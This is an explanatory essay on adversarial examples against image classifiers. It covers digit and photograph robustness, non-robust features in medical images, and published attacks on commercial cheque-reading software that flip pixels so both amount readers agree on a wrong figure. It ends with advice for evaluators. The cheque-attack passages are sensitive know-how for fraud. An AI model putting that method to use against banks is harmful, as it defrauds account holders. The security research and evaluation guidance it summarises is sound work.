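The networks that classify photographs did far worse, even though the attacker was allowed changes only a tenth to a twentieth as large as those for digits. Much of MNIST's advantage comes from its nearly black-and-white pixels. Using a threshold to set each pixel to black or white removes most changes to a digit, but it doesn't help with photographs, whose pixels take the full range of values.

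The two lower figures are the best among the networks tested, but they may not be records. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues did not include that network. With 1,000 images, chance could also shift each result by about three percentage points. Neither the omitted network nor chance comes close to accounting for the 26-point gap. The gap remains despite many attempts to build robust networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench for this budget alone, published between 2018 and 2024.

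In 2014, adversarial training reduced overfitting and made a digit network slightly more accurate on ordinary digits. In the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images and widened the gap between training and test performance. Their theory allows for a wider gap, because its upper limit on the gap includes a term that grows with the size of the change allowed to each image and does not vanish as the number of training images increases. An upper limit can't prove that the gap is large, but their measurements and earlier experiments found that it was. The loss in ordinary accuracy is harder to measure because, as *VanillaBench* points out, a comparison with general leaderboards mixes the effect of training with differences in architecture.

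### Protection in one norm, again

Schott and colleagues found that a digit network trained to resist L-infinity attacks could be easy to fool with L0 attacks. Networks that classify photographs have the same weakness. Scionis and colleagues reported these robust accuracies for five CIFAR-10 networks, at the usual budget for each norm.

| Network | L1 of 12 | L2 of 0.5 | L-infinity of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
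| Best in L-infinity | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.9% |
| ResNet-18 trained for L-infinity | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-18 trained for L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Trained for L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Trained for L0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0% |

The two ResNet-18 networks are the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and come from the same research group. The network trained for L2 scored 13 points lower in L-infinity and 39 points higher in L1 than the one trained for L-infinity.

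Testing at a single perturbation budget can mislead, even within one norm. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. This supports the older advice to plot the whole curve of accuracy against budget. The same advice applies to the 2014 results on digits, which cover only a budget of 0.25.

Photographs also allow colour changes, which are impossible in grey digits. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an experiment in which shifting the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 photographs, while preserving their brightness, cut a convolutional network's accuracy to below 10%. Such a shift keeps the objects' shapes intact, but the change in pixel values can be very large in any norm.

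Larger networks and more training data raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to work that the same paper reviews. That accuracy is projected to level off near 90%, partly because some of the altered photographs fool people as well. The digit experiments of 2020 had run into a similar limit. Greater size has not consistently made language models more robust to deliberately altered inputs.

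## What the digit results say about trusting a classifier

Classifiers that scored near 99% on new digits misread a 3 with a faint smudge beside it and mistook television static for a digit. So we can't infer from a high test score that a classifier has learned what each digit looks like. The same inference would be sound for a person, because someone who can read 99 out of 100 digits written by strangers can also read the smudged 3 and see that static is not a digit.

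### What a test score measures

Test error is the probability that the classifier misreads an image from the same source as the test set:

test error = P(f(x) ≠ y).

An attack estimates a different quantity, the probability that a digit has at least one misread image within the budget:

error under attack = P(f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε).

A classifier's worst-case error rate is the share of digits that it misclassifies under at least one small change δ. This is never smaller than its error rate on unmodified digits, because δ can be zero. But it can be close to 100% when the ordinary error rate is close to 0%, because a digit counts as an error if even one of the images near it is misclassified. A test on 10,000 unmodified images measures an error rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points, but this precision applies only to the ordinary error rate.

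*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* records a remark by Martin Azizyan, an audience member at a discussion of the first results, that a classifier could be wrong on images arbitrarily close to every digit without changing its average error. The notes add that the training images are isolated points. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of MNIST's size, and the training set contains 60,000. Training rewards correct answers only at those points, so the network is "doing exactly what it's designed to do".

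Even a far better test score might not be enough reason to trust a classifier. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset with many dimensions on which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in 100 million.

### Reading digits without the concept

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared them to a Potemkin village, a row of sham house fronts that looks real only from the road. The classifiers work on the images that usually occur, but an attacker can make them fail by using images that don't.

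Maxout networks misread digits that had lost contrast but kept their strokes, and they gave confident answers to noise. A model that had learned what makes a 3 a 3 should do neither, so these failures are the best evidence that the networks had learned something else. Separately trained networks shared many of these mistakes, which rules out one unlucky training run as the cause.

However, there is no agreed test for having learned a concept, and the evidence can be stronger or weaker. After adversarial training, a maxout network misclassified far fewer altered digits, and Goodfellow and colleagues found its weights more localised and easier to interpret. Gilmer and colleagues note that small perturbations may also fool people who have only a limited time to look, so a misreading alone can't show that the reader lacks the concept. Still, the undefended networks misclassified most of the altered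 digits from 2014, nearly all of which a person with time to look can read.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that training could partly correct classifiers' vulnerability to small changes, but also that the models themselves might be "intrinsically flawed".

### Patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues argue that the classifier has learned something true about the data, though not what people would have chosen. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, and features scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1:

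- a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero;
- it is robustly useful if the average is still above zero after an attacker has made y × f(x + δ) as small as the budget allows for each image.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose y × f(x) averages 0.1, and an attacker can lower it by 0.3 on any image. The feature helps on ordinary images, but under attack the average falls to −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not discourage the use of such a feature, because the feature lowers the loss.

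To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training photograph, pick a class at random and alter the photograph slightly until the classifier gives that answer.
3. Relabel the photograph with the chosen class. To a person, a picture of a dog may now have the label "cat".
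4. Train a new classifier on these photographs and labels.
5. Test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a harder version, every photograph in a class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. Anything visible in the training photographs then pointed to the wrong answer, yet the new classifier still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class of normal photographs.

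The relabelled photographs also supported the researchers' explanation of transfer. Across five network designs, the first classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned most from the relabelled photographs.

The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed, from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. A simple candidate in digit images is Tanay and Griffin's always-blank corner pixel, which predicts nothing but which an attacker can still use.

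The patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are entangled with features that people do recognise. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people who had to guess which label a computer would give an adversarial image did well above chance on most of the images tested. The same paper raises the question of whether people would use these patterns if they could see them. They surely wouldn't for digits, because an image is a 3 only if people read it as one. A hidden pattern could be worth using to detect disease in a scan, because whether the disease is present doesn't depend on what anyone sees there.

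In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. Classifiers trained only on the relabelled images beat chance on all five. They scored 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

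The team also trained classifiers adversarially, which discourages them from using non-robust features. They tested these classifiers on normal images and on images with faults such as blur, noise or altered contrast. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, normal | 88.6% | 76.1% |
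| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, normal | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The non-robust features improved the test score but seem to have made the classifier worse on lower-quality images. A hospital that looked only at the normal test images would pick the classifier that does worse on blurred ones. Adversarial training doesn't always help, though. It didn't give the best results on corrupted chest X-rays, and on MNIST-C it made a digit network much worse at reading brightened and foggy digits. Mouton and colleagues didn't try training on the corruptions themselves, which might have narrowed the gap.

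They think that relying on such features probably makes a classifier less trustworthy, because a doctor can't check or justify a decision based on them. But they add that nobody has established whether doctors would prefer a more interpretable model to a more accurate one.

### Would an attacker bother?

Gilmer and colleagues accept that the failures are real but doubt that they matter much for security. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

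Crude attacks also work on digits. Gilmer and colleagues took the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2017, which resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and altered only background pixels more than two steps from the ink. Its accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, trying new angles until the network made a mistake. This took a median of six tries and required no access to the weights. In both cases the changes were obvious, but the digit was still readable.

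The simplest attack is to submit unaltered digits until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defences that raise the error rate on unaltered digits make this attack easier. In the 2026 results of Asante and colleagues, adversarial training doubled that rate, so the average number of attempts would fall from 156 to 78.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate section of the paper. The number of errors matters less to an attacker than how easy they are to find and repeat, and whether other models share them. Images made with the fast gradient sign method are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but anyone with the gradient can produce one at will. Goodfellow proposed choosing a model based on how often an attacker is likely to be present. By Asante and colleagues' figures, the adversarially trained network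 reads more digits correctly overall if more than about 0.7% of the images come from an attacker. This assumes that all errors are equally serious and that the attacker stays within the limit of 0.3, which the line and background attacks did not.

### Altered digits on a cheque

Cheque reading is a good test of these arguments because it is a real use of digit classifiers and thieves have a reason to fool them. The system that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998 was already reading several million cheques a day. J.P. Morgan Payments processed more than 130 million cheques in 2025, according to *JPMorgan’s AI robot boasts 99% accuracy in check, document processing* (Trivedi, 2026).

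A paper cheque has to be scanned before a classifier can read it, so the classifier doesn't receive the attacker's exact pixels. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) tested whether altered digits would still fool a classifier after printing and scanning. They printed and scanned an image to see how it changed, then simulated the changes on a computer: a shift of one pixel, some noise, a slight blur, and cropping to 27 by 27 pixels followed by resizing. They separately tested binarising, a normal step in reading documents that turns every pixel fully black or white.

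The experiment used 10,000 digits altered by the fast gradient sign method and 10,000 altered along the gradient itself. A LeNet network misread all of them before any processing. The table shows the share it read correctly after processing.

| Processing | Unaltered digits | Gradient sign | Gradient itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Shift | 95% | 65% | 68% |
| Noise | 99% | 28% | 58% |
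| Blur | 99% | 59% | 65% |
| Crop and resize | 98% | 78% | 76% |
| All four | 98% | 80% | 71% |
| Binarising only | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Graese and colleagues went further than their results when they concluded that, for reading text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". For the gradient sign images, the program had increased the change only until the network first made a mistake, so those digits lay just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance could push them back. Even so, a fifth or more of the altered digits still fooled the network after all four capture steps, although nobody had designed the changes to survive processing.

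Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed what happens when the attacker does plan for it. Their method looks for one altered image x′ that works on average over many random transformations t:

maximise the average over t of [log P(wrong class | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x))],

where d measures the visible difference from the original x, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. The transformations included rescaling, rotation, shifts, noise and changes of brightness, much like the capture steps. The team altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the intended wrong answer 96.4% of the time. Planning may not even be necessary, since Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found that many ordinary adversarial photographs still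 fooled a classifier that viewed them through a phone camera.

Binarising an image erases faint changes, so it calls for a different kind of attack. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, flipped whole pixels between black and white. At each step, their program flips the pixel that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right answer. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities. They attacked a convolutional network that read binarised MNIST digits with 99% accuracy. Flipping seven or fewer of the 784 pixels fooled it on 80% of the digits. A second version flips only pixels on the edges of strokes, which takes slightly more flips but is harder to notice.

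They then licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. Unlike a single digit classifier, this software has a safeguard. One model reads the amount in figures, another reads it in words, and the system flags the cheque if they disagree. The attack therefore has to make both models read the same wrong amount. It first lowers both models' confidence in the true amount, then picks the wrong amount that both rate as most likely and pushes each model towards it. This succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques. In one case, the software read a cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both readings.

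Balkanski and colleagues submitted the altered cheques as image files and didn't print them, so their result doesn't show that the changes would survive scanning. But customers now deposit cheques by phone, and an attacker can make the phone send a stored file instead of a photo. Graese and colleagues had acknowledged that their findings didn't cover images submitted this way. The attack also took thousands of queries per cheque, which a bank might notice, though an attacker with a copy of the software could run the queries privately.

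A fraud that fools the software can still fail. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the bank keeps a picture of the cheque, and a teller who compares it with the transaction will see the wrong amount and reverse the transaction. A traditional forgery, which also deceives the teller, may be more attractive. But that argument depends on somebody looking at the cheque before the money is gone, and the bank has less reason to look when the software reads the amount with high confidence.

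### What an evaluator should ask for

A claim of robustness should state the threat it covers. Gilmer and colleagues recommend basing that threat on a real system and specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Some attackers must keep an image's content recognisable, some only need to avoid suspicion, and some can submit anything. When customers deposit cheques by phone, a realistic attacker can send any image file, may own a copy of the software, and wants both models to read the same wrong amount. Resistance to faint grey changes is weak evidence of resistance to this attacker, who will flip whole pixels at the edges of the strokes. The evaluator should also ask for the error rate on ordinary cheques, in case the defence has raised it.

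An evaluation must use attacks designed for the system under test, including its preprocessing. Graese and colleagues measured their 99% after binarising the images, but with attacks that were not designed to account for that step. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later proved weaker than first reported. They also treat it as a warning sign when a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker. Such a result means that the stronger attack missed changes that would have worked, as happened with the adversarially trained network of 2014.

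Rubbish inputs need a separate test because good results on altered digits don't carry over to them. Random noise alone is too easy a test, as results from the maxout network trained to reject it showed. A supplier of a cheque reader should also test letters, stray marks, badly cut digits, and images found by searching for inputs that the system classifies confidently. The share of rubbish the system rejects means little unless the supplier also gives the share of real digits it accepts at the same threshold.

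Finally, confidence should fall when the classifier is wrong, because a bank relies on it to decide which cheques a person must check. The maxout network of 2014 failed this test even after adversarial training. The RBF network passed it, but only against an attack that wasn't designed to cause confident mistakes, and a real attacker would try to cause them. About three-quarters of the successful attacks on cheques left the software at least 50% confident in the wrong amount in both places where it is written. An evaluator can ask how many altered cheques the system accepts and how many of those it gets wrong, which are the same two figures that banks used in 1998 for ordinary cheques.
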